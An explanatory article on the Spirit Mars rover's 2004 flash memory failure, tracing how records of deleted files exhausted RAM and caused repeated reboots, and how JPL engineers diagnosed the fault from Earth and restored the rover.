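# The Spirit rover's flash memory failure of January 2004, its recovery, and JPL's later work on verifying flash file systems

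## The rover's computer, storage and links to Earth

Spirit was a six-wheeled, solar-powered rover that NASA landed on Mars on 4 January 2004. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, operated it and its twin, Opportunity, which landed on 25 January. Mission engineers count time from landing in Martian days, or sols, of about 24 hours 37 minutes. On Sol 18 (21 January), Spirit ran out of working memory because its file system kept a record of every deleted file, and its computer rebooted. Within a day the rover was rebooting continuously and could no longer switch itself off at night. The team regained control on Sol 21, with the rover in a reduced but usable state, and spent the next 11 sols finding the cause and recovering data. Normal operation returned on Sol 32 and science resumed on Sol 33.

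In their 2005 paper *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Glenn Reeves and Tracy Neilson traced the failure to a design error in a commercial software module and two wrong settings. Reeves had been the architect of the rover's flight software (the programs that run the spacecraft), and Neilson had led the work on its fault protection.

Eight months before the failure, JPL (2003) described its Laboratory for Reliable Software (LaRS) as newly established. The laboratory studies how to make mission-critical software dependable, from early design to operation in flight. Its researchers later built and tested their own flash file systems.

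### Memory and file systems

Spirit's computer had 128 megabytes of random-access memory (RAM), which holds running programs and their data but loses its contents when the power goes off. The rover also had two kinds of memory that keep their contents without power. One was flash memory, the kind that stores photographs in a phone. The other was a few megabytes of EEPROM (electrically erasable programmable read-only memory), which held small, important items such as command sequences.

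Memory on its own is a long row of numbered cells. A file system consists of software and the records it keeps on the device, which together organize those cells into named files and directories. A directory is a stored list that gives each file's name, size, date and the place where its contents begin.

Spirit's file systems used a library that came bundled with its commercial operating system. Reeves and Neilson call it the DOS Library, because it arranges files in the format of DOS, the old personal-computer operating system. The rover had no disk drives. Instead, a separate driver for each type of memory let the DOS Library treat RAM, EEPROM and flash alike as if they were disks. The result was seven file systems of very unequal size:

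| File system | Memory | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Flash | 224 megabytes | Science and engineering data products |
| RAM | RAM | 4 megabytes | Temporary storage of files sent from Earth |
| Temporary | RAM | 2 megabytes | Temporary storage of data products |
| Sequence (primary and secondary) | EEPROM | 700 kilobytes each | Command sequences |
| Downlink (primary and secondary) | EEPROM | 50 kilobytes each | Tables for transmission to Earth |

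The flash file system was about thirty times the size of the other six combined. Nearly everything the mission was meant to collect passed through it as data products. A data product is a file of science or engineering data plus a second file that describes it, with details such as the time of collection and the priority for transmission.

The flight software reserved most of the RAM at start-up, normally leaving a little over 4 megabytes free. An operating-system module, which Reeves and Neilson call the Mem Library, allocated blocks of this free RAM on request. The free RAM was roughly a fiftieth of the capacity of the flash file system, which needed some RAM of its own.

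The DOS Library needed RAM to mount the flash file system, the step at start-up that makes a file system available to programs. It read every subdirectory in turn and, for speed, built a linked set of records in RAM describing the whole structure. Whenever a program created or changed a file, the DOS Library updated both the RAM records and the flash. The RAM records were lost each time the rover powered down, and the DOS Library rebuilt them from the flash at the next start-up.

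The amount of RAM used to mount the file system depends on the number of directory entries and hardly at all on the size of the files. A thousand tiny files use far more RAM than one enormous image. Because the computer mounts the file system at every start-up, a reboot reads the same directory structure back in and does not clear a problem caused by it.

### How flash differs from a disk

Flash memory suits spacecraft because it has no moving parts, is light, uses little power and stores a lot of data in a small space, but it is considerably more awkward to use than a disk. *Randomized Differential Testing as a Prelude to Formal Verification*, a 2007 LaRS paper by Groce, Holzmann and Joshi, describes NAND flash, the type that missions typically use to store data. In NAND flash, cells form pages and pages form larger blocks. Software can read or write a single page but can erase only a whole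 block.

Unlike a disk, NAND flash cannot overwrite old data in place. A write combines the new data with the old by a logical AND, so it can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. If a page holds 1100 and a program writes 1010 over it, the page ends up holding 1000. Only erasing the whole block sets the bits back to 1. *CertiFlash* (Gupta, Kabra and colleagues, 2026) lists the same constraints for current solid-state drives, where a page is commonly 16 kilobytes.

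When a file changes, the software writes the new version to a fresh page and marks the old page as outdated. When fresh pages run short, it has to reclaim the outdated ones, which programmers call garbage collection. If a block has two current pages and two outdated ones, for example, the software copies the current pages to free pages in another block, updates its record of where they are, and only then erases the old block. This uses two free pages and frees four. Because the copying needs free pages, a flash file system keeps some blocks in reserve. A reboot in the middle of a write can also leave a page with corrupted contents.

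Blocks also wear out. Each can be erased only a limited number of times, and it becomes more likely to fail as it nears that limit. Groce and colleagues explain that the manufacturer supplies a list of blocks that are bad from the start, and that the file system has to add to the list as more go bad in flight. Error-correcting hardware repairs some, but not all, of the damage that radiation does to stored bits.

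Wear levelling software spreads erases across the blocks to keep a few from failing early. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) distinguishes two methods. Dynamic wear levelling directs frequently changing data to blocks that have been erased few times. Static wear levelling moves rarely changing data from lightly worn blocks to heavily worn ones, which frees the lightly worn blocks for data that changes more often. Garbage collection, by contrast, adds wear because every page it copies is an extra write.

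Opportunity later had trouble with its flash memory that may well have been caused by wear. JPL's *Memory Reformat Planned for Opportunity Mars Rover* (2014) reported a dozen computer resets in one month and named worn-out cells as the leading suspect. Some of the trouble came from one of the rover's seven banks of flash chips. For about three months the team ran Opportunity without flash. JPL's *Opportunity Working in No-Flash Mode for Now* explained that the team had to send each sol's data to Earth before the rover shut down, because anything left in RAM would be lost overnight. Even after the team had changed the software to avoid the bad bank, JPL's *Rover Amnesia Event Follows Latest Memory Reformatting* reported that the cause was not clearly understood.

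On both rovers, a separate software layer beneath the DOS Library handled erasing, wear levelling, reading and writing. Spirit's fault on Sol 18 arose above that layer, in the way the DOS Library used RAM, and not in the flash chips.

### Links to Earth

Spirit could transmit directly to the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network on Earth in the X band, a range of microwave frequencies. It could also send data by ultra-high-frequency (UHF) radio to a spacecraft orbiting Mars, which relayed the data to Earth.

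The direct link could use either of two antennas on the rover. The high-gain antenna carried more data, but motors had to steer it towards Earth, and the software needed the antenna's current direction to do this. The low-gain antenna was fixed and needed no pointing, but it was slow. After certain faults, the software dropped to 10 bits per second on this antenna. A half-hour session at that rate delivers 18,000 bits, or a little over 2 kilobytes.

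Two orbiters, Mars Odyssey and Mars Global Surveyor, served as relays. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *From Mars to Earth*, the mission planned to use the direct sessions with Earth mainly for commands and for high-priority engineering and planning data, while the orbiters carried the large volumes of science data. Each orbiter passed over twice per sol, Mars Global Surveyor between 1 and 2 p.m. and between 1 and 2 a.m., and Odyssey between 4 and 5 p.m. and just before dawn. The UHF antenna needed no pointing, and the UHF path was completely separate from the X-band one, so a jammed high-gain antenna could not explain silence on UHF.

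The operations team scheduled communication windows in advance, specifying a start time, duration and radio configuration for each. For each window, the rover switched itself on if necessary, prepared its data, set up the radio and began to transmit. The team could also command an extra window at short notice. The rover could send real-time data, which its software generated during the window, and recorded data, which the software had to read from the flash file system.

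The shortest transmission was the beep, a burst of carrier signal from the low-gain antenna with no data on it. A beep could show that the rover had received and executed a command. The team also built beeps into the rover's master sequence, the list of commands that governed its activities. A master sequence usually covered two sols, and the next sol's sequence was supposed to replace it halfway through. The timing of the beep showed whether the new sequence had taken over or the old one was still running.

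The designers had made the rover mainly responsible for starting communication, which Reeves and Neilson think was a good choice. If a spacecraft transmits only when Earth contacts it, silence has many possible explanations. When the rover follows a known timetable, a signal that arrives at an odd time or data rate is evidence about which part of the software has been running.

### Sleep and waking

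Spirit did not have enough power to stay on all the time. In a NASA podcast, JPL engineer Rob Manning said the Mars rovers worked between 4 and 10 hours a day, and described them all as basically battery-operated vehicles. Spirit's solar panels charged its batteries by day. At night the rover entered a state engineers call sleep. Most of its electronics were then off, including the processor and the radio receiver, so commands sent to it had no effect. Only the mission clock and the battery charger board stayed on, and the board could turn the processor back on, according to an earlier draft of the paper by Reeves and Neilson.

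A normal sol began before dawn, when the rover woke for an orbiter pass, sent the previous sol's data and went back to sleep. It woke again in time to warm the motors of the high-gain antenna for a direct session at about 9:00 local solar time, when it sent more data and received the day's commands. Science filled the middle of the day, with further windows in the afternoon. At around 15:30 the software shut down the rover, which could wake again for a later orbiter pass. The shutdown software brought the flash file system to an idle state before cutting the power.

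If nothing else had woken the rover, it started when the current from its solar panels first reached 2.0 amps that sol, usually at about 9:30. This backup, which engineers call a solar wake-up, did not require a working timetable.

### What the rover did when something went wrong

Radio signals take between 8 and 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, and the rover was out of contact for much of each sol. It therefore had to deal with many faults before anyone on Earth knew of them.

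The rover's flight software consisted of many tasks, which are programs that run side by side. A health monitor continuously checked whether the operating system had suspended, or stopped, any of them. The designers considered a suspended task a severe error that should never occur, so the monitor reset the electronics, including the computer, and the flight software restarted.

Restarting a computer clears many temporary errors, but if the same error recurs during each start-up, a computer that reboots immediately will do nothing but reboot. The rover's software therefore delayed any further reset that it found necessary during start-up. The first two delays lasted 15 minutes each and the third lasted an hour, after which the pattern repeated. During a delay, the rover could still process commands and open communication windows. Because signals took time to travel between Earth and the rover,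 the hour-long delay gave controllers by far the best chance to intervene. The start-up software also alternated between stored copies of the flight software, so that one damaged copy could not by itself keep the rover in a loop.

Another response dealt with the X-band link. If the radio hardware failed, or the software could not point the high-gain antenna, the software declared an "X-band fault". It abandoned the window in progress, moved later direct windows to the low-gain antenna at 10 bits per second, and set the receiver to accept commands at only 7.8125 bits per second. Low power, a mission clock failure, and too long a period without commands from Earth also changed the command rate, but a reboot alone did not. The team could therefore tell whether one of these four responses had run by finding out which rate the rover responded to.

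The rover had two protections against low power, one in software and one in hardware. The software changed the communication settings, replaced the scheduled communication windows with one at 11:00 each sol, and shut the rover down to save charge. If the batteries kept draining anyway, the battery charger board disconnected them from the rest of the rover, cutting power to the electronics whatever state the software was in. The clock drew its power directly from the batteries and kept running. The solar panels would restart the rover in the morning.

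The last resort was crippled mode, an idea JPL carried over from its 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission. Most commands to the rover depended on working flight software, but the crippled-mode command was one of the few processed by hardware alone, so it could take effect even when the software was malfunctioning. It only set some bits in a hardware register that the flight software checked at start-up. If they were set, the software left the flash file system alone and created an empty one in RAM under the same name, so other programs could open and save files without being changed.

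The substitute file system was about a tenth the size of the one in flash, and it lost its contents whenever the power went off. The team used the command to regain control on Sol 21. The register also lost its contents without power, so the team had to resend the command every morning it wanted the rover to start with the substitute.

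## How deleted files exhausted the memory and caused repeated reboots

In the DOS format, a directory is a file containing a list of slots, each of which holds one file's details. Every slot in a new directory is filled with zeros, which mark it as never used. To create a file, the DOS Library searches the list from the top and takes the first slot that is either unused or left over from a deleted file.

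To delete a file, the DOS Library replaces only the first letter of the file's name with a special value, E5 in base 16. This marks the file as deleted, so a later file can reuse its slot in the directory. The flash space that held the file's contents becomes free.

Reeves and Neilson identified a design flaw in how the DOS Library represented these slots in RAM. The library kept no record of slots that had never held a file, but it kept one for every deleted file so that the records in RAM would match the directories in flash. Deleting a file therefore freed space in flash but no RAM.

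As a result, the RAM that a directory needed depended on the largest number of files it had ever held. Here is how this works for a single directory:

| Step | Files in the directory | Records in RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Programs create 1,000 files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Programs delete 990 of them | 10 | 1,000 |
| The rover restarts | 10 | 1,000 |
| Programs create 500 more | 510 | 1,000 |
| Programs create another 600 | 1,110 | 1,110 |

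One directory cannot use another's empty slots, so the total number of slots is the sum of the directories' maximums. Suppose programs fill ten directories with 100 files each, emptying each directory before filling the next. The rover never holds more than 100 files at once, but the DOS Library ends up with 1,000 records. Only removing the directory itself frees the RAM that its slots take up.

### Two wrong settings

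The DOS Library kept its records in a private area of RAM that started at 256 kilobytes. One setting controlled whether this area could grow into the rover's free RAM, and another could cap its size. Spirit's settings allowed growth and set no cap. Each time the area filled up, the library took another 256 kilobytes. About 16 of these steps would use up the roughly 4 megabytes the rover normally had free.

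This growth broke the project's development guidelines, which, according to an earlier draft by Reeves and Neilson, did not permit programs to claim memory as they ran. Programs could request memory only while the flight software was starting up, and they never released it, which made memory use predictable. JPL enforced this rule for the software it wrote, but not for the commercial software.

The other wrong setting was in the Mem Library. Engineers could choose what it did when it could not meet a request for RAM. Ideally, the file operation in progress would have failed. A program might then have been unable to create a file, but the rest of the software could have kept running. Spirit's setting instead silently suspended the task that needed the memory. The health monitor then found the suspended task and reset the computer.

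### Files left over from launch

By Sol 18, Spirit had accumulated files over seven months of flight and two and a half weeks on Mars. Some belonged to software the rover no longer used. Roger Klemm, a data management engineer at JPL, describes these files in Ron Wilson's *The trouble with Rover is revealed* (2004), an article for the trade paper EE Times.

Shortly after the June 2003 launch, engineers recognized serious shortcomings in the onboard software and sent the spacecraft a complete replacement. The new software used different directories, so the team needed to delete the old ones and their files. On Sol 15 it sent Spirit a utility program to do this, but the rover received only one of the program's two parts. The team planned to resend the other on Sol 19. The data management team's calculations had not accounted for the old directories still being there.

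Wilson's article dates the memory failure to Sol 19, shortly before the second part was due. Reeves and Neilson date it to Sol 18, and their account is better because they match each reset to a particular activity on that sol. Wilson also writes that Spirit stopped communicating on 21 January, which was Sol 18.

Reeves and Neilson do not mention the utility, but they confirm that the obsolete files and directories were still in flash. When the team deleted them on Sol 27, the continual rebooting stopped. The utility would therefore probably have prevented the failure on Sol 18 if both parts had arrived in time, but it would not have removed the underlying problem. According to Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble* (2004), engineers thought at the time that they might have to reformat the flash every week or two.

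Deleted files were only part of the load on the RAM. Nobody had yet deleted the leftover files, which Klemm put at about a thousand, so they would have needed records in RAM even if the DOS Library had discarded its records of deleted files. Reeves and Neilson do not say how much of the RAM went to deleted files and how much to existing files.

### The three resets on Sol 18

Once free RAM was nearly gone, any activity that created enough new files could reset the rover. This happened three times on Sol 18.

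The first reset came during the morning's direct session with Earth. Spirit was testing the motor that moves a mirror in its Miniature Thermal Emission Spectrometer, an instrument that identifies minerals by their infrared light. The test generated many files recording the motor's movements, and the DOS Library needed more RAM to keep track of them. The Mem Library could not supply that memory, so it suspended the task that was writing the files to flash, and the health monitor reset the computer.

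About two hours later, during another communication window, the rover calibrated the sensors that measure where its high-gain antenna is pointing. The calibration created more files of the same kind and caused a second reset.

The third came in the afternoon, during a window for sending data to an orbiter. The flight software automatically created a file listing the data products on board for each such window, and this time there was no memory for it. The software did not create this file for a beep, so Spirit could still send one when the team commanded it earlier that afternoon.

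### Why restarting did not help

Each restart cleared the RAM, but the deleted files' slots remained in the flash directories. When the DOS Library mounted the file system again, it rebuilt the same records and used the same amount of RAM to hold them. The next attempt to create a file failed as before.

Accounts differ on when the memory ran out. Mission manager Mark Adler told reporters that mounting the flash file system took more RAM than the rover had, Spaceflight Now reported. In Reeves and Neilson's account, the mount used up the available memory, and the failure came when the software next tried to create a file. The events of Sol 18 fit their version better. Spirit ran for about two hours between its first two resets, and the software could not have run normally for that long if the mount had failed.

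The continuous rebooting probably began early on Sol 19, when Spirit woke to send data to an orbiter and ran out of memory again. After that, it failed during start-up, so the software delayed each reset by 15 minutes or an hour. This resulted in three resets every hour and a half, or about 48 a day. Rayl (2004), in *Spirit is "In Recovery"*, put the total at more than 125.

Spirit's failure is one of 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023 that Prokop (2024), a NASA software specialist, reviewed in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. Prokop found that rebooting rarely fixed software that was producing wrong output and only sometimes fixed software that had stopped producing output. She advises designers not to rely on a reboot to clear every fault.

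### How one suspended task blocked the others

Several tasks on Spirit used the file systems, and two tasks changing the same records at once could have corrupted those records. The DOS Library prevented this with a semaphore, a software lock that only one task can hold at a time. A task took the semaphore before using the shared records and released it afterwards.

When its request for more RAM failed, the task was holding the semaphore that controlled access to the file systems. The task was then suspended and could not release the semaphore, so every other task that needed the file systems had to wait. This explains several symptoms that at first seemed unrelated.

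Spirit sent no recorded data because the task that read stored files for transmission could not access them. The task that passed new telemetry (data about the rover's condition and activities) to the radio hardware was also stuck. The transmitter kept resending the last frame, or unit of data, left in its buffer. In one session on Sol 20, Earth received 11 complete frames, all identical.

The blocked semaphore also kept the rover awake. The shutdown software needed the semaphore to idle the flash file system. It had no time limit after which it would switch off anyway, so it kept waiting and the processor stayed on. Each reset cleared the semaphore, but during the next start-up another task ran out of memory while holding it. The file systems then stayed locked throughout the delay before the following reset. Spirit failed to shut down on both Sol 19 and Sol 20.

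### Why testing and review missed the fault

JPL had three years to take the rovers from concept to launch. Reeves and Neilson consider this compressed schedule the main factor behind the failure. The software team kept reordering its priorities and had time only for the most important problems.

One unfinished task was a study of the DOS Library's memory use. Some of the developers knew that the library could enlarge its private memory area and had identified this as a possible problem. They chose the initial settings expecting to replace them once tests showed how often the library requested more memory, how much it ever took, and whether any combination of activities could use up all the free RAM. The tests produced no memory errors, so there was no immediate need to finish the study, and Spirit went to Mars with the initial settings.

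The developers did not know how the library handled deleted files. They believed that the only limit on the flash file system was its total capacity. They also thought that another part of the flight software limited the number of files, because it allowed no more than 8,192 data products at a time. That limit did not cover the records of deleted files.

Klemm remembered this somewhat differently. He told Wilson that the data management team had recognized early in planning that the directory structure, as well as the flash itself, limited the number of files. If so, some people at JPL were watching the number of files while the software developers thought that only their total size mattered.

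No developer was responsible for reviewing the DOS Library, so the project used it without closely examining how it worked. The library also allocated RAM temporarily and freed it correctly. According to Reeves and Neilson, this harmless behavior made developers and testers less alert to the similar but faulty behavior that caused the failure.

JPL tested the rovers extensively and rehearsed Mars operations several times, but neither the tests nor the rehearsals produced the failure. The test rover held fewer files during these rehearsals than Spirit did on its first sol. The team had simulated the journey to Mars, but not every turn, maneuver and communication session of the real flight. The surface software and procedures were still immature, so the rehearsals produced fewer data products, and fewer kinds of them, than the real mission.

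The rehearsals were also too short. Rayl reported mission manager Jennifer Trosper as saying that the longest had lasted 10 days, whereas the failure came on Sol 18. In Rayl's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* (2004), Reeves said the team had tested the system up to what it considered the largest number of files the system would ever produce. The real mission went beyond those tests.

Evidence that Reeves and Neilson report suggests that the team could have found the problem without a longer rehearsal. After the failure, the team went back to the data from one rehearsal and found that free memory had been falling. The measurements were sparse, because the software gave them a low priority for transmission, but the trend was visible. Nobody had analyzed them before the failure. Reeves and Neilson still doubt that anything except a rehearsal long enough to run out of memory, which would have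 taken more than 11 sols, would have exposed the failure, and they say the schedule had no room for one.

Spirit had also been sending measurements of its free memory since launch, but in a format that the team's usual analysis tools did not handle. Only a few of the software developers knew the measurements existed, and nobody examined them until after the failure.

Engineers acknowledged within weeks that more testing before launch could have caught the problem, although it would have slowed a project already short of time, as Fordahl (2004) reported for the Associated Press. Reeves and Neilson also recommend a more modest step, a formal list of unfinished work, which would have ensured that someone completed the study of the DOS Library.

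### What was the root cause?

People who worked on or studied the failure have disagreed about what the error was. In their 2005 paper, Reeves and Neilson call the root cause a design error in the DOS Library and say the two wrong settings made its effects worse.

Reeves had explained it differently in February 2004, just after the recovery. He told reporters that the problem was the rover's configuration, which had let the file system take memory as needed. "The bug, in my opinion, is we should have restricted that," he said, according to Rayl. The investigation was still under way, and he described files accumulating in general, without mentioning deleted ones. The later paper may therefore reflect what the team learned in the meantime.

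NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004), an entry in the agency's collection of advice for future projects, attributes the failure to incorrect configuration parameters in two operating-system modules. But one of its seven recommendations is to avoid the "problematic file system", which suggests that NASA did not think correct parameters would be enough.

In *Establishing Flight Software Reliability* (2014), a paper on JPL's later efforts to test its software, Groce, Havelund and colleagues offer a third view. They argue that, strictly speaking, neither the flight software nor the file system had a bug. Both behaved as described, but because testing was limited, engineers did not understand what would happen when the two worked together. Klemm said something similar about the setting that suspended tasks: "the operating system was doing exactly what we'd told it to do." This view fits the settings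 well but is less convincing for deleted files, because the developers had not known that the DOS Library would keep records of them.

If JPL had corrected only one of these errors, by making the DOS Library discard its records of deleted files, Spirit would have had more free RAM on Sol 18. It could still have run out later if enough files had built up, and the same settings would then have caused the same reboots.

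Even if the library had kept its records, with both settings right the DOS Library would have reached a fixed limit without touching the rest of the free RAM. If it had then handled the error properly, Spirit would have been unable to save some new files but could still have communicated with Earth and slept at night. Reeves and Neilson agree that a fixed limit would have been the correct design and would have prevented the failure, but they warn that nobody had explored how the library would behave when it reached that limit.

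The wrong settings therefore explain why a shortage of memory for file records endangered the whole rover. Even with the correct settings, the DOS Library would have kept filling its allotted memory with records of deleted files. Reeves and Neilson consider this a fundamental flaw for any long mission.

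## How JPL diagnosed the fault from Earth and restored the rover

For three sols the team had almost no data from Spirit. The team worked out what was wrong mainly from when the rover transmitted, at what rate, and which commands it responded to. The fullest account, by Reeves and Neilson, gives clock times in local solar time at the landing site.

### Sol 18: the signal drops out

The morning's direct session with Earth began on time at 9:00. Eleven minutes later, Spirit's data showed errors in the commands it was receiving, and its signal became patchy. At 9:16 the signal disappeared, 14 minutes early. The team blamed poor weather at the Deep Space Network station in Canberra, Australia. It did so again when it heard neither the beep from the new master sequence at 10:00 nor the one from the old sequence at 10:10.

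At 11:20 the team commanded a half-hour session on the high-gain antenna and heard nothing. It still mainly suspected the ground station, but began to consider a pointing fault or broken radio hardware. At 12:45 it commanded a beep, which arrived as predicted, and a beep in the afternoon's master sequence arrived too. Spirit was therefore executing commands sent at the normal rate, so none of the four fault responses that change the rate had run.

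When the 14:00 session on the high-gain antenna also failed, a pointing error looked like the best explanation, because the rover had sent its beeps on the fixed low-gain antenna, which needs no pointing. The team spent the two hours before Odyssey's pass running the same command sequences on its best test equipment and found no fault. Odyssey then detected nothing from the rover's UHF radio, which needs no pointing either, so the team dropped the pointing explanation. The remaining candidates were low power, overheating, the communication software, the card connecting the computer to the radios, and resets.

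### Sol 19: an answer at the fault rate

At 1:45 Mars Global Surveyor picked up a UHF signal from Spirit that began on schedule. For 2 minutes and 20 seconds, the signal carried only a repeating filler code. Mission manager Jennifer Trosper later compared it to finding that "the UHF radio was on and nobody was home", according to Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004). The rover had woken at the right time and turned on its radio, but its software had sent it no data to transmit.

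Spirit then missed two scheduled sessions and did not respond to beep commands at the normal rate. The team finally received a beep that afternoon after sending the command at 7.8125 bits per second, the rate the software sets after a serious fault. One of the four fault responses must have run since about 13:30 on Sol 18, but the team had a reason to doubt each of them:

| Fault response | Reason to doubt it |
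|---|---|
| Low power | The last data from Sol 18 showed no power problem, and Spirit did not open the 11:00 window that this response adds |
| Mission clock failure | Spirit had woken on time for the 1:45 session |
| Too long without commands | The timer was not due to run out until later on Sol 20 |
| X-band fault | It should not have affected the UHF link |

Resets could explain why both radio links had failed, but a reset does not change the command rate. In JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* (2004) for 22 January, project manager Pete Theisinger said no single explanation fitted all the events. Corrupted flight software and corrupted memory were among the possibilities, and the test rover at JPL had not reproduced the problem.

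### Sol 20: many resets and a failed shutdown

At 9:55 Spirit opened a ten-minute session on its own at 10 bits per second. It sent one garbled packet, which engineers at first decoded as coming from the year 2053. The contents were useless, but the team concluded from the session's start time and data rate that the X-band fault response had run.

The team commanded a session on the low-gain antenna and received the same frame of data over and over. At 11:50 it tried again, asking for different data, and this session finished because it happened to fall within one of the hour-long delays between resets. The data showed that the computer had been resetting repeatedly. *Spirit remains in 'critical' condition* (Harwood, 2004) reported more than 60 resets in two days, about what the pattern of delays would have produced since early on Sol 19.

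The resets had also indirectly caused the change in command rate. According to an earlier draft by Reeves and Neilson, the software marked the high-gain antenna's position as unknown whenever the antenna was moving, because constantly saving the exact position would have required too many writes to EEPROM. One of the resets on Sol 18 interrupted a movement, so the position was still marked as unknown when the software restarted. At the next session on that antenna, the software could not point it, declared an X-band fault and changed the command rate. The UHF link had failed as a direct result of the resets. On Sol 19 the team had been looking for a single event that would account for everything, but one fault had set off another.

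Spirit's electronics were warmer than predicted and its battery charge was lower, so the rover had probably stayed awake overnight. The test of the spectrometer's mirror motor on Sol 18 had also never finished, which placed the first reset during that morning's direct session. The team had thought it lost that session to bad weather.

The team now wanted Spirit to sleep so that its batteries could charge. During the 14:00 session, the team commanded the rover to shut down, and its signal stopped at the predicted time, as if the command had worked. Fifty minutes later, the team commanded a beep and received it, which would have been impossible if the rover were asleep. JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* (2004) for 23 January reported that Spirit had stayed awake after two shutdown commands.

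The team also tried to cancel the next few UHF sessions to save power, but Earth had set and the commands did not get through. At 16:23 Spirit unexpectedly completed a full session with Odyssey and sent 73 megabits. Most of this was fill data, which carries no information, and none of it was recorded data. The team then had the orbiters switch off their radio beacons overnight so that Spirit's UHF radio would not respond to them.

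By the end of the sol, the team could rule out corrupted software, one of its main suspicions. The start-up software had been alternating between two stored copies of the software, and both failed in the same way, which was unlikely if each had been damaged separately.

However, this did not rule out a fault in the flash chips. Greco and Snyder explain in *Operational Modification of the Mars Exploration Rovers Flight Software* that each copy was stored partly in its own bank of EEPROM and partly in flash.

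The missing recorded data was more specific evidence, because Spirit could send data its software had just generated but nothing the software had to read from flash. Engineers therefore suspected the flash chips, the flash file system, or the software that read stored files for transmission.

A fault in any of these could also explain the resets and the failed shutdowns. Theisinger explained in Harwood (2004), *Spirit upgraded to 'serious' condition*, that the software had to set up its files in flash when the rover started up and close them before it shut down. Trosper credited the lead software architect with a hunch that the trouble came when the software mounted the flash file system at start-up.

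### Sol 21: starting without flash

In crippled mode, Spirit ran without its flash file system, which let the team test this idea. If the rover behaved normally, the fault was probably in the flash or in the software that used it.

The team sent the command repeatedly from 8:30 to 11:08. The earliest attempts could not have worked, because Spirit was off. During the night the low-power software had tried and failed to shut the rover down, just as the team's own commands had failed the day before. Sometime between 4:28 and 6:15, the battery charger board disconnected the batteries, and the rover stayed off until sunlight on its panels restarted it at 8:57. The team suspected this when it heard nothing at 9:35, and confirmed it when a signal arrived at 11:00, the time set by the low-power response.

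The crippled-mode command takes effect only when the software next starts, so the team also commanded a reset. Theisinger said the engineers timed the commands so that they would see the slow 11:00 signal begin and then the computer restart. Spirit started without using the flash file system and transmitted at 120 bits per second for nearly an hour, according to JPL's *Spirit Condition Upgraded as Twin Rover Nears Mars*. At that rate, an hour is enough to send about 50 kilobytes. The repeated resets had stopped.

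At 12:20 the team commanded Spirit to shut down for 24 hours. The team then requested two beeps and received neither, which meant that the rover was asleep. The successful shutdown was strong evidence that the fault involved flash, because the same kind of command had failed the day before. Opportunity was due to land about 12 hours later.

### What made the recovery possible

Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without crippled mode, whose command the stuck software could not block.

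The team also had to keep the rover alive and learn enough to know this was the right command to send. The battery charger board saved the batteries after every attempt to shut the rover down through software had failed. The delays between resets gave Spirit time to receive commands, and one delay lasted an hour, which was enough time for it to send the data that revealed the resets. Because the rover opened sessions on its own, the team learned something even from sessions that delivered no usable data.

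### Finding the cause

Spirit was stable but not repaired, and the team had to send the crippled-mode command again every morning.

Spirit now woke at about 9:00, when sunlight reached its panels, and Earth set at 15:30. This gave the team about six and a half hours each sol to send commands, and every transmission drained the batteries. The team could use the afternoon Odyssey pass, but not the morning relay passes, because the rover would have rebooted after 15 minutes. Reeves compared the link to reporters' slowest dial-up connection. He said in Rayl's report that the team pursued several theories at once to get the most from each session.

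The test on Sol 21 had not shown whether the chips or the software were at fault, because crippled mode avoided both. On 25 January, Theisinger said the leading theory was that the file management software had reached a condition it could not handle. Spaceflight Now's *Bogged down software could explain Spirit's ailment* (2004) reported two other possible causes that the team could not yet exclude. One was a fault in the circuit board that controls the motors, since the trouble had started during a motor test. The other was a burst of particles from the Sun on the day of the failure. Such particles can disturb flash memory while the computer is reading or writing it, and Spirit had been doing a lot of both.

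Diagnostics that day found the flash hardware healthy. On Sol 25 the team recalibrated the sensors on the high-gain antenna and could use the antenna again. This gave the team faster links in both directions and was evidence against a general fault in the motor electronics.

Crippled mode made the software theory harder to test because the records of the failure were in the file system, which the rover was not using. The team had to invent ways to capture the error and retrieve the evidence. It copied out parts of the flash, searched them for event records, and tried to trace what each task had been doing at the time of the failure. It eventually recovered data from Sol 18, a history of free memory, and data on the suspended task. This evidence and a scan of the flash supported the theory that the computer was running out of RAM.

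Trosper had described deleting files as a way to check whether their number was the problem. On Sol 27 the team deleted many obsolete data products from the launch software, along with their directories, and started Spirit in its normal mode. The continual rebooting stopped. According to JPL's *Mars Rover Spirit Restored to Health*, the team deleted thousands of files in all, many of them from the flight to Mars.

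### Erasing the flash

Although Spirit now started normally, the team decided to erase its flash file system and build a new one. The repeated resets and failed file operations had damaged some of the stored data. Reeves said the file system had at first looked mostly intact, but the team realized it was probably corrupted when they tried to retrieve science files on 27 January. Erasing everything would remove any damaged data, including any the team had not found. The new directories would also contain no slots from deleted files.

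First the team had Spirit send the most valuable data still in flash, including atmospheric observations it had made on 16 January in coordination with the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter.

The erasure carried a serious risk because both copies of the flight software were partly in flash, outside the file system, and a command that erased the wrong area could have destroyed them. The team also had a small fear that the original fault lay in the flash chips or the hardware connecting them to the computer after all.

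On Sol 31 the team shut Spirit down early to charge its batteries and cool its electronics for a nine-hour working day. At 6:30 on Sol 32 (4 February), the team started the rover in crippled mode and copied the flight software into RAM as a backup. They then ran a command sequence that erased the flash in small chunks and checked both stored copies of the software after each one. The sequence would have stopped if a command had failed or a check had found damage.

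The rover had to make these checks itself because getting a decision from Earth was slow. Greco and Snyder estimate that sending data to Earth, making a decision and returning a command takes at least half an hour at Mars's average distance.

After the erasure finished and the software copies passed their checks, the team had Spirit reformat its flash memory and restarted the rover in normal mode. The next sol, Spirit brushed the dust off a rock named Adirondack. JPL's *Healthy Spirit Cleans a Mars Rock; Opportunity Rolls* described this as the first brushing of a rock on another planet.

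### New operating rules

Reformatting cleared the old records, but the DOS Library still handled deleted files the same way. The project therefore adopted new rules for both rovers. These rules reduced the risk but made the team more cautious about collecting science data.

The most important rule was to stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes or less. That was enough for about three more of the DOS Library's 256-kilobyte requests. The team needed regular measurements of free memory to apply the rule, so it permanently raised the transmission priority of the start-up data that contained them, along with the results of an automatic check of the file system.

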